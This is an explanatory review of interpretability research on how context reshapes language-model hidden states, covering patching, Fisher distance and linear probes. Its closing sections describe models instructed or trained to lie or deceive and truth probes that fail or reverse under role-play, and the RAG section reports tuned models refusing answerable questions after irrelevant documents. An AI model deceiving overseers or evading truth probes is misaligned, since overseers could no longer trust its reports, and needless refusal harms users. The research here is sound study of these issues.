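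Deeper layers can still depend on more distant text, because each layer builds on the output of the one before it. If every layer reached back 50 tokens, the second layer could use text 100 tokens back and the tenth could use text 500 tokens back, without any specialisation. This may be enough to explain a result in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025), which estimates the entropy (a measure of variety) of Llama 3.2-1B's hidden states at positions from 1 to 1,024. Entropy rose with the amount of preceding text and then levelled off, later in deeper layers. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) also found that predictions taken from earlier layers are closer to those of a simple model that uses only the previous word.

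The model's top prediction often depends on less text than its hidden state does. Vakilian and colleagues measured how much of the most recent text Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B needed to predict the correct next token with a probability at least 0.2 higher than that of any other token. In documents of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens, the last 96 tokens were enough in 75% to 80% of cases. They counted only cases the model got right with the full text, which probably favours easy predictions. When they instead required the whole probability distribution to stay close to the original, many more cases needed a large part of the text.

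### Changing only the distant text

The opposite test leaves the nearby text alone and disturbs the rest. Sun and Hsieh (2024), in *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*, split each text into a long prefix and a short suffix, shuffled the tokens of the prefix, and compared each suffix token's hidden state $h_i$ with its new one, $h_i'$. Their measure, anisotropy-calibrated cosine similarity (ACCS), is

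$$\mathrm{ACCS}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\cos(h_i,h_i')-A,\qquad A=\mathbb{E}_{i\neq j}\big[\cos(h_i,h_j)\big]$$

The baseline $A$ is the average cosine between randomly drawn suffix states, taken from both the original and the shuffled texts. A high ACCS means the order of the distant text has little effect. Sun and Hsieh used about 100,000 pairs for the first term and 500 million for the baseline.

They took passages from public-domain books and shuffled a growing part of the prefix, starting from its beginning. In the Llama 3.1 models, ACCS stayed high until the shuffling came close to the suffix, then dropped sharply. The same happened in Mamba-2 and mLSTM, which are recurrent models without attention. In two hybrids of recurrence and attention, ACCS declined steadily instead, which suggests that the whole prefix affected their hidden states.

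Shuffling keeps the same words, so this test detects only the effect of their order. If the prefix affected a hidden state only through its topic, shuffling would hardly change that state. The result for Llama 3.1 therefore doesn't mean that distant text has no effect.

Low scores are also hard to interpret because ACCS, like adjusted self-similarity, can't be high when the baseline is close to 1. Llama 3 8B had low scores on texts longer than those in its training, as did a small transformer that Sun and Hsieh trained. They describe these models as taking in too much noise from the prefix, but attribute the low scores mainly to a higher baseline. They also found that hidden states become more alike as the prefix becomes less regular, so shuffling itself raises the baseline. High scores don't have this problem because they require both high similarity and a low baseline.

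ACCS nevertheless showed a difference that a standard measure of prediction did not. Sun and Hsieh tried more than 40 values of a setting in their small transformer that controls how quickly attention fades with distance. Some versions predicted the suffix equally well but differed widely in their ACCS scores and in their ability to retrieve a fact from a long text.

### Giving familiar words a new role

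A context can also give a word a role unrelated to its usual meaning. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk on the grid, moving one square up, down or sideways at each step, and gave Llama-3.1-8B only the sequence of words visited. To predict the next word, the model had to give higher probability to the current word's neighbours on the grid.

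At each context length, they averaged each word's hidden states over the last 50 tokens and plotted the 16 averages along their first two principal components. With enough context, the plot looked like the grid. They measured the change with the Dirichlet energy,

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert \bar h_i-\bar h_j\rVert^2$$

where $\bar h_i$ is the average for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar hidden states. It would also be low if all 16 words had the same hidden state, but standardizing the vectors rules that out and gave similar, though noisier, results.

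The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly. Larger grids needed more context, and the turning point followed a power law in grid size. In a later reproduction with the same model and a four-by-four grid, the probability assigned to valid next words reached about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 tokens.

Other models need very different amounts of context. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, repeated the experiment with four instruction-tuned models. They recorded the context length at which distances between hidden states best matched distances on the grid, in two late layers:

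| Model | 4×4 grid | 5×5 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 300 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 850 | 1,550 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 350 | 650 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 100 | 800 |

The match was best at these lengths, but it may have appeared at shorter ones. In some cases it got worse again with more context.

A word's new role in the context doesn't erase its old meaning. In a similar experiment with words on a ring, the representations of "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 of Llama and almost opposite each other at layer 26, matching their places on the ring. When the ring used the days of the week in a scrambled order, the first two principal components still showed the normal week, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. The model's predictions still followed the new order once it had enough context.

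### Copying as a simpler explanation

Park and colleagues suggest that the model infers the grid's structure and uses it to predict the next word. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a 2026 reply, argues that copying is enough to make these predictions. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head adds information about each token to the hidden state of the next one. An induction head then attends to the words that followed earlier occurrences of the current word and makes them more probable. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, the two must be neighbours, so "bird" is always a valid next word after "apple".

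The reply tests this by switching off heads in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Heads switched off | Probability on valid next words |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

The grid was still visible in the hidden states without the top 32 induction heads, but not without the top 32 previous-token heads. This suggests that the grid pattern comes from mixing each word with the one before it, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. In a simple simulation, the reply gives each word a random vector $e_i$ and adds the average vector of its neighbours:

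$$\tilde e_i=e_i+\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}e_j$$

This step alone makes the grid appear in a plot of the principal components, because random vectors in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular and mixing makes neighbours more similar. In the middle of the grid, the cosine between adjacent words rises from 0 to 0.4 and between diagonal words to 0.1, while words more than two steps apart stay at 0. Individual hidden states also fit this account, since the hidden state of "math" tended to lie between the averages for "math" and "plane" when it followed "plane".

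Park and colleagues had considered copying and rejected it because Llama learned too slowly. With 16 equally likely words, the chance that the current word has appeared before reaches 96% after only 50 words, so a perfect copier would improve much faster than Llama did. But this rules out only perfect copying. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which uses the same task, treats the point where copying becomes possible as a marker, not as a limit on what a model can learn about the grid.

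They also have causal evidence that the pattern matters. On the grid, when they moved the current word's hidden state to another word's coordinates on the first two principal components, the top prediction was a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the change. This doesn't decide between the two accounts, because the move may also make the hidden state resemble the other word's more closely, in which case an induction head would copy that word's successors.

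The timing remains a problem for the mixing account, as acknowledged in the reply. Previous-token heads work from the start of the text, but the grid appears only after many tokens. Park and colleagues used a window of 50 tokens at every length beyond 50, so better averaging can't explain the delay. Something else about the hidden states must change as the context grows.

Lepori and colleagues found that models make little use of the grid pattern outside the walk. The models reliably predicted valid next words when the walk was at the start of their own reply. They did much worse when the same walk was in the user's message, with a few formatting tokens between the walk and the prediction, even though the grid was just as clear in the hidden states. This drop is consistent with copying, since the last token is no longer a word from the walk.

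In a second task, the prompt gave the walk and then examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The best accuracy on the four-by-four grid was about 40%. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty. The words' hidden states also matched the grid less well in the examples than in the walk.

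These results come from an artificial task that can be solved by copying pairs of words. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) uses test walks that share no four-word stretch with the earlier context, but a model can still copy single pairs. The reply also cites a 2025 study by Itay Yona and others in which examples in the prompt did override a word's meaning, so changes in hidden states may have more effect in other settings.

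### Placing a document before the question

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) changed this large part of the context while keeping the question the same. They examined the hidden state of the last prompt token, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. They compared prompts with no document, a document that helped answer the question, a document on a similar subject that didn't help (a distracting document), and a document retrieved for a different question. The models were Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 17B and Qwen3-Next 80B.

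In the final layer, the unrelated documents moved the hidden state furthest from its position without a document, and the relevant ones moved it relatively little. The larger the movement, the more often the model declined to answer. In the base models, which had no instruction tuning, the movement caused by unrelated documents largely disappeared. The table shows Gemma's answers to trivia questions that it could answer correctly without any document:

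| Document | Base: correct | Base: declined | Tuned: correct | Tuned: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 92.4% | 3.4% | 90.4% | 3.1% |
| Distracting | 79.5% | 4.7% | 8.5% | 61.8% |
| Unrelated | 89.4% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 97.6% |

Both versions were given an equally irrelevant document, but only the tuned one usually refused to answer. Much of the shift in its last-layer hidden state therefore seems to reflect the coming refusal rather than the document's content. Adding three distracting or unrelated documents to a relevant one left the hidden state close to where it was with the relevant document alone, and the tuned models still answered most of the easy questions.

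The effect of a document on the hidden state changes with depth. In Llama 4, the hidden states for all three kinds of document overlapped at layer 12, far from the state without a document. By layer 23, the states for unrelated documents had separated from the others. After layer 35, the states for relevant documents moved back towards the state without a document, and by layer 46 they were close to it. Comparing only the last layer would miss most of the effect that a relevant document has in the middle layers.

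Relevant documents changed most of the tuned Gemma's answers to hard trivia questions while barely moving its hidden state in a two-dimensional plot. Yeh and Li define a hard question as one that the model gets wrong without a document, and Gemma answered 65.2% of them correctly with a relevant one. They conclude from the small final movement that relevant documents mostly confirm what the model already knows and often fail to influence it on hard questions, but the 65.2% result counts against the second claim. The movement may look small because the difference between answering and refusing takes up most of the plot.

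## Checking whether a difference in hidden states changes the output

A small movement of a hidden state can reverse a model's prediction. Take a hidden state $h$ of length 100 after the last layer, and leave out the final normalization. Two candidate next tokens, A and B, have the unembedding vectors $w_A$ and $w_B$, and the gap between their scores (the logit gap) is $(w_A-w_B)\cdot h$. Suppose $w_A-w_B$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to $h$. The gap is then 0, so the two tokens are equally probable. Adding a vector of length 5 along $w_A-w_B$ gives a new hidden state whose cosine with the old one is

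$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{100^2+5^2}}=0.9988$$

The logit gap rises to 5, which multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^5\approx148$. If no other token has any probability, A goes from 50% to 99.3%. (In a model with 4,096 coordinates, the final normalization would typically shrink the vector to length 64. The gap would then be 3.2 and the factor about 24.)

If a hidden state has length 100, adding a perpendicular vector of the same length in a direction that later computations ignore lowers the cosine similarity to 0.71 but doesn't change the prediction. Real models have few directions with no effect at all, but many with almost none. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much small movements in different directions change the output of GPT-2 Small. When the directions are ranked by influence, the influence falls by a factor of more than a million within the first few hundred.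 The change in output grows with the square of the movement, so a step in one of the weak directions has to be about 1,000 times as long as a step in the strongest to have the same effect. Training puts little pressure on a model to remove differences in these weak directions. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) points out that contexts that call for similar predictions can have hidden states that differ in directions that don't affect the output.

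Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) found early evidence of this mismatch in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They gave seven models related to BERT paraphrases with a blank, such as "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___". Two paraphrases produced the same answer only 50% to 61% of the time, depending on the model. When they clustered the last-layer hidden states at the blank, the clusters mostly grouped sentences by wording rather than by the subject of the fact. The quality of the clusters had almost no correlation with how consistently a model answered. The exception was one version of BERT, with a correlation of 0.395 ($p<0.05$), but with seven models tested, at least one would reach that significance level by chance about 30% of the time. Elazar and colleagues suggest that distances between hidden states largely reflect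 features of a sentence that don't affect the answer.

### Patching one occurrence into another context

Patching tests directly whether two hidden states are interchangeable. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the procedure with two prompts and three runs of the model. For the word "bank", it works like this:

1. Run the model on "The steep bank" and save the hidden state of "bank" after layer $\ell$.
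2. Run the model on "The local bank" and record the next-token distribution $P$.
3. Run it on "The local bank" again, replace the hidden state of "bank" after layer $\ell$ with the saved one, let the remaining layers finish, and record the new distribution $\tilde P$.

The KL divergence then measures how much the replacement mattered:

$$D_\ell=\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,\tilde P)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{\tilde P(v)}$$

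If $D_\ell$ is 0, the two hidden states are interchangeable for this prediction, whatever their cosine. In the opening example, the cosine is 0.9988 but the divergence is 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Cho and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to study how much a word's representation depends on neighbouring words.

Patching the hidden state at "bank" after the last layer always transfers the whole prediction at "bank" itself, because the unembedding uses only that state, but has no effect on predictions at later words, because no attention remains to carry the change forward. Both results follow from the architecture, so the informative patches are those at intermediate layers.

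A small $D_\ell$ in an early layer means that the two states are interchangeable at that layer, but the model can still distinguish the contexts later. The patch replaces only the information gathered at "bank" so far, and later layers can read "local" from its own position.

### Swapping the hidden states of ambiguous words

Scott and colleagues patched 66 to 86 homonyms per model, using sentence pairs such as "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". The homonym had to be at the same position in both sentences. They kept only pairs whose predictions diverged by more than 1 nat and whose lists of most probable tokens overlapped by less than 40%. After each layer, they swapped the hidden states between the two sentences and counted how many of the ten most probable tokens now matched the context the state came from.

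| Share of top ten matching the source | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.34 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28–0.34 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.23–0.24 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.95 |

The early values are about what one would expect if the swap did nothing, since the two lists could overlap by up to 0.4 beforehand. The late values are high partly by construction. A swap after the last layer can only affect the prediction at the swapped word, so the results imply that Scott and colleagues read the predictions there. The middle layers give the strongest evidence. In Qwen2.5-32B, a swap in these layers (15 to 48 of 64) transfers about two thirds of the top ten with at least 15 layers still to run.

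They also divided the patched prediction's divergence from the original prediction by its divergence from the source's prediction. A ratio of 1 means the patched prediction is equally far from both. For homonyms, the ratio rose from about 0.1 in the early layers to between 600 and 1,300 in the late ones. The large values mean only that the divergence from the source's prediction is close to zero, so a ratio of 1,200 doesn't indicate an effect twice as strong as a ratio of 600.

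Scott and colleagues' evidence that the predictions move apart in late layers is weaker. They got a prediction from each layer using the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate hidden state by the unembedding matrix as if it were the final hidden state. In GPT-2, the average divergence between the predictions in the two contexts rose from 2.1 nats in early layers to 10.7 in middle layers and 16.5 in late layers.

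Longer vectors alone can produce such a rise. Suppose one hidden state gives a logit gap of +1 between two tokens and the other gives −1, so the divergence is 0.46 nats. If both vectors become ten times as long without changing direction, the gaps become +10 and −10 and the divergence rises to 10 nats. The final normalization would remove the effect of length, but Scott and colleagues don't mention applying it before the unembedding. A narrower conclusion doesn't depend on the lens. The selected sentences give final predictions that differ by more than 1 nat in every patched pair, so the last hidden states must differ in a way that affects the output, however high their cosine.

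In another experiment, they set the activations of one layer to zero. In Llama, this reduced the distance between the two occurrences by only 4% to 14% in later layers, but reduced the divergence between predictions by 95% to 100%. These results are hard to reconcile with the description of the experiment, although they appear to show a clear separation between differences in hidden states and differences in predictions. If the hidden states at every position were zero, the two contexts would be identical from then on, and the distance would disappear too.

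### When a patched state does not fit its new context

The injectivity theorem implies that a left-to-right model almost surely never produces the saved last-layer state of "bank" when the preceding text is "The local". The later layers therefore process a combination that never occurs with normal text, and their response may not show how they usually work.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) separates harmless from pernicious mismatches between natural hidden states and those produced by an intervention. A mismatch is harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect the behaviour under study. It is pernicious if it activates pathways that natural hidden states leave inactive, because the output may then change as the researcher expected but for the wrong reason. A pernicious mismatch may also change behaviour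 that the researcher did not test.

They proved that, for almost any arrangement of natural states, patches that replace only some coordinates will eventually create unnatural ones. For example, suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(1,0)$ and the second from $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Replacing the whole hidden state avoids this problem because the model produced the saved vector. However, the combination of that vector with the hidden states at other positions may be unnatural. In GPT-2, for instance, a state saved at position 2 and inserted at position 5 still contains information about position 2.

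*reward-lens* (2026), a software library, checks for unnatural states by fitting a Gaussian to activations from normal runs and flagging any patched activation whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds a default cutoff of 2. It treats a flagged activation as harmless if the patch changes the output by less than 10% of the original difference. The default cutoff is far too low for whole hidden states, because a typical point in a 768-dimensional Gaussian has a Mahalanobis distance of about 28, so the check would flag nearly everything. A cutoff taken from held-out natural states would fix this, but the check would still miss a natural vector patched into the wrong context.

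Control patches are more useful here. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends patching in unrelated states, along with testing other prompts and removing the states altogether. For the stability of a token, three controls would give $D_\ell$ a scale:

- "Bank" from another run on the same text should give a divergence near zero, and anything above zero is numerical noise.
- "Bank" from a different context with the same meaning shows how much an ordinary change of context matters.
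- An unrelated word from the same position serves as the counterpart of the random-pair baseline.

Patching replaces the hidden state of "bank" in one sentence with its hidden state from another. If a replacement from a sentence where "bank" has a different meaning changes the prediction no more than one where it has the same meaning, the patch gives no evidence that the model uses the difference in meaning at that layer.

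### Angles, lengths and predictions

Patching a whole hidden state changes both its direction and its length. In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) separated the two in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used 1,000 Wikipedia passages of 15 tokens and 1,000 of 500 to 600 tokens, all ending in a full stop. At each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the distance separating two hidden states and the divergence between the model's predictions at those tokens.

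Both the angle and the Euclidean distance tracked the predictions more closely in deeper layers for the full stop, which is the same token in every passage. For the fourth token from the end, which varied, only the angle did so, and only in roughly the last third of the network. Euclidean distance therefore seems to fail mainly because the tokens being compared are different. This is less of a concern when all the occurrences are of one token, but the evidence for that comes from a single punctuation mark, which acts as an attention sink in some models.

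They tested whether changing a hidden state's direction or length changes the output, using 144 prompts that ask which month comes a given number of months after another. For each month, they averaged the directions of the last token's hidden states over all the prompts for which the model predicted that month. Turning a hidden state to another month's average direction, while keeping its length, shifted the model's output towards that month in the last third of the layers. Changing its length to the other month's average, while keeping its direction, had no effect at any layer.

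Haim and McNamee conclude that the angle determines the prediction in late layers, while the length carries information about the token and its context that does not affect the prediction. The evidence about length is weaker. The rescaling barely changed the vectors if the average lengths for the twelve months are similar, and nobody tested what information the lengths contain. After the last layer, length can't affect the prediction in these models because the final normalization removes it. Before that, length can matter because an update of a given size turns a short vector further than a long one.

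### Weighting distance by its effect on the output

A researcher can also predict the effect of a small change without making it. If $\delta$ is a small change to the hidden state $h$ at layer $\ell$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_h\,\Vert\,p_{h+\delta})\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta,\qquad G=J^\top HJ$$

The matrix $J$ describes how the last hidden state responds to small changes at layer $\ell$. The matrix $H$ is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives their tokens. The Fisher metric is $G = J^\top H J$. For a small difference $\delta$ between hidden states at layer $\ell$, the distance $\sqrt{\delta^\top G\,\delta}$ weights each direction by its effect on the output.

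With only two possible tokens, the approximation becomes $\tfrac12p(1-p)g^2$, where $p$ is the probability of A and $g$ is the change in the logit gap. At $p=0.5$, a change of 0.5 gives 0.0313 nats, compared with the exact 0.0309. At $p=0.99$, the same change gives 0.0012 nats, about 25 times less, because the model is already nearly certain. The approximation fails for large changes, such as the change of 5 in the opening example, where it gives 3.1 nats instead of the exact 1.8.

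*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) tested the formula on small changes across 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, using 11 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. The median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, and the range was 0.948 to 1.224.

Picozzi also explains why plain distance has no fixed relation to behaviour. Multiplying one coordinate of the hidden state by 10 and dividing it by 10 in the next step would change the cosines and Euclidean distances, but leave the outputs and the Fisher distance the same. The Fisher distance also gives little weight to a rogue dimension if setting it to zero barely affects the predictions.

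A few directions account for most of this metric. Wang and colleagues estimate its effective number of dimensions at 2% to 17% of the total in GPT-2 Small. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the estimate was below 0.2% (about eight of 4,096), although they considered only 50 directions when approximating the metric for these models. The hidden states for two occurrences of "bank" can therefore be far apart in thousands of dimensions with almost no effect on the next token.

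### Small edits with uneven effects

How much the Fisher distance improves on plain distance depends on where one evaluates it. In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) compared the two on input embeddings. They took 200 messages to a bank's chatbot and made 50 versions of each by replacing one token with another that had a similar embedding. For every pair of versions of the same message (255,000 pairs per model), they compared the distance between the prompts with the divergence between the model's next-token predictions. The table gives the average rank correlation.

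| Distance | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Cosine | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Fisher, at one prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fisher, average of both prompts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Fisher, added up along the line between them | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The comparison puts Euclidean distance at some disadvantage. The replacements were all close neighbours, so the edited prompts were nearly the same distance apart, but the predictions still changed by very different amounts. Replacing function words such as "in" or "my" tended to have the largest effect.

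The gap between the three Fisher versions shows how quickly the metric changes. GPT-2 was about four times as sensitive halfway between two prompts as at either end, probably because the embeddings at the midpoint don't belong to any token. The accurate version needs six evaluations per pair, whereas running the model once on each prompt gives the divergence itself. Only the version computed at one prompt could save work, by predicting an edit's effect before the model runs on the edited prompt. Cavanagh and colleagues tested this on edits to the original messages. In Qwen3, its correlation was 0.22, about the same as Euclidean distance at 0.21. In GPT-2, it was 0.35, compared with 0.06 for Euclidean distance.

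The Fisher distance seems suited to small differences between hidden states, such as rounding noise. It is a local approximation, and the hidden states for "bank" in two unrelated texts are usually much too far apart for it to be accurate. In that case, patching measures the effect on the output directly.

Splitting a token in two is an even smaller edit, because the text stays the same. Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, made 526 such splits, one at a time, in 20 sentences. They measured how each split changed the probability OLMo-2-7B gave to a fixed continuation. The median split raised the loss by 0.11 nats, which lowers the probability by about 10%, but 39.2% of splits made the continuation more probable. The worst split raised it by 4.02 nats, which divides the probability by 56. Among the splits that raised the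 loss, the worst tenth accounted for a third of the total increase.

The combined effect of several splits was also hard to predict from their number. Wolf and colleagues split 16 sentences step by step, up to 20 times, in 50 random orders each. A rise common to all sentences explained 36% of the variance in the change in loss, differences between sentences explained 43%, and which splits were made explained 21%. In nine sentences each further split raised the loss more than the one before, in four it raised the loss less, and three showed no clear trend.

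These measurements cover only the output, so they don't show whether the most harmful splits also moved the hidden states furthest. But Wolf and colleagues found that training could bring the hidden states of differently split prompts much closer together without making the model's behaviour match to the same degree.

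## What varying hidden states mean for probes and feature dictionaries

Many interpretability tools reduce a hidden state $h$ to its position along one direction. A linear probe for truth, for example, computes a score $w\cdot h+b$ and labels a statement true if the score is above zero. Anyone who applies the probe to new texts assumes that the direction $w$ means the same there as in the training texts.

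Suppose that in context $c$ the hidden states of true and false statements have the averages $m_c+\tfrac12\delta_c$ and $m_c-\tfrac12\delta_c$, and that the probe's direction $w$ points along the difference $\delta_0$ from the training context. If a new context moves only the midpoint $m_c$, all scores shift by the same amount, so true statements still score higher than false ones and a new cutoff repairs the probe. If the context instead turns the difference by an angle $\theta$, the gap between true and false scores is proportional to $\cos\theta$. The gap halves at 60° and vanishes at 90°. Beyond 90°, false statements score higher than true ones, and no cutoff can repair the probe. The usual measure of a probe, AUROC, is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a complete reversal, and it doesn't change when all scores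 shift by the same amount.

### Truth directions that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found such reversals in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and supplied each answer in turn. They recorded the hidden state at the answer token and trained a linear probe to predict from it whether the answer was correct. Every recorded state belongs to "Yes" or "No", so the study measures how context changes the hidden states of these two tokens. The summary measure, the margin, is the probe's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one, added up over the questions.

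Lampinen and colleagues first tested a short exchange in which the user declares it opposite day and asks for reversed answers. After a few examples, the factuality probe's margin on held-out questions turned negative. An ethics probe trained the same way on moral questions also reversed. But the model's answers had reversed too, and its accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, so the factuality probe might have been tracking the expected answer rather than the truth. The team therefore added opposite-day examples, labelled by what is actually true, to that probe's training data and used the more robust version for the remaining tests.

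They then placed long conversations before the questions. In one, a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. Gemma had written neither script. The researchers simply inserted the text as if the conversation had taken place. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but for questions about the topic of the conversation it became negative. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

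| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness script | After the chakra script |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

When Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side almost unchanged, the margin reversed similarly. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. Qwen3 14B reproduced the opposite-day result, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance even without a conversation, so the longer scripts could not test it fairly.

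The stability of the general questions is less certain than the reversals. The researchers chose the layer partly by how well the probe classified general questions inside the target conversations, which favours a stable result. They found the same ordering at every layer where the probe worked, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the reversals. With a second method, Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for a truth direction without labels, even the general questions often fell below chance after a conversation. The study covers only a few conversations. The right answer to "Do you experience qualia?" is also open to dispute, so the chakra questions are better evidence.

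### Changed representation, role or mislabelled probe

Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the hidden states follow the role the model is playing. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker. In the chakra conversation, the margin partly recovered when they added a turn where the model criticizes its earlier replies. Science fiction that the model had supposedly written at the user's request had much less effect, even when the story was about a language model becoming conscious. A lasting change in what the model treats as true probably wouldn't come and go from one message to the next.

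This explains what causes the change, but not whether the hidden states still contain the truth while the model plays a role. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) examined the intermediate layers of Llama-3.1-8B after telling it either to answer honestly or to lie. For each instruction, they computed a factuality direction by subtracting the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones. After the layers where the hidden states for true and false statements separated, the two directions were nearly parallel, but they then rotated until they were almost opposite in the late layers. Before this rotation, a classifier could distinguish true from false statements well under either instruction, so the hidden states contained the truth before the model produced a lie.

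The late reversal may mostly reflect the answer the model is about to give, because a true statement leads to "True" under one instruction and "False" under the other. In a spatial task, the direction separating left from right also turned when the model had to answer from another person's viewpoint. Copying the outputs of a few attention heads from lying runs into honest runs both changed the answers and turned the direction. Yang and colleagues conclude that the lie and the turn have a common cause, not that the turn produces the lie.

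Even when the directions are almost opposite, one probe may work in both contexts. If two differences of length one have a cosine of $c$, a probe pointing along their sum separates true from false in both, with a gap of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

At $c=-0.9$ the gap is 0.22, which is smaller than the original gap of 1 but in the right direction. Such a probe exists unless $c=-1$. A reversed score therefore doesn't prove that the hidden states lack a stable truth direction, since the probe may have learned the wrong direction from its training data.

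*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) constructs a case where this happens. The prompt gives the model a secret, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally conversations could be tracking either. With a rival, they are always opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to one. In a Gemma-2-9B trained to deceive rivals, the ally-trained probe's AUROC for truth on rival conversations was 0.006 at the final layer. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may only be detecting a retained copy of the secret, since the prompt states it outright. Still, the result shows that one probe can score near zero for truth when another can recover the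 truth perfectly from the same hidden states.

*Linear representations* used the same remedy for one competing label by including opposite-day questions, where the true answer differs from the expected one. Another competing label is what the model's usual character would consider true, which matches the true answer in all of the probe's training data. A probe that tracked the character's view would fit every training example and reverse in the chakra conversation. To test this, a researcher could add truth-labelled questions from several role-play conversations to the training data and then try the probe on a new conversation. Lampinen and colleagues trained only on opposite-day questions and questions without a conversation, so their results show that this probe is unreliable in long conversations but don't rule out a better one.

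The competing label can be as simple as the order in which people are mentioned. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) uses prompts such as "Ruby eats the tuna" and "Simon eats the guava" and compares the hidden states for a question about each person. The difference between them kept its direction when the names changed, but reversed when the order of the two facts changed. A researcher who had tested only one order might have concluded that this direction represents the person instead of the order of mention.

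### How far probes and steering vectors transfer

Probes can fail when a statement changes only slightly. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple facts and tested them on the same kind of fact with a "not" added. The probes were nearly perfect on the original facts from layer 4 onward, but on the negated facts their AUROC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10. Probes in the middle layers did well on both. A high score on the training task therefore doesn't show which layers' probes will transfer.

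The middle layers also look best in *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026), which measures the angle between a statement's truth vectors with and without a relevant document in the prompt. In four models, the two vectors were nearly perpendicular in the early layers, came closest in the middle ones (around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B) and then levelled off or moved apart again. Documents that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector more than documents that agreed with it. The angle never reached zero, but this is weak evidence of a real change in direction, because Adarsh and colleagues computed the angle for one statement at a time. Two vectors that share the same fixed part are still 60° apart if each also has an equally long, unrelated part of its own.

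Which changes matter depends on the task. In medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that changing the style of language left the truth direction largely intact, while negation and switching to a different set of exam questions both broke it. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained probes on three-line summaries of conversations to predict whether a model would step in. These probes did little better than chance on the full conversations. Probes trained on the full conversations showed much the same overall pattern, so the information was present in both but in different directions.

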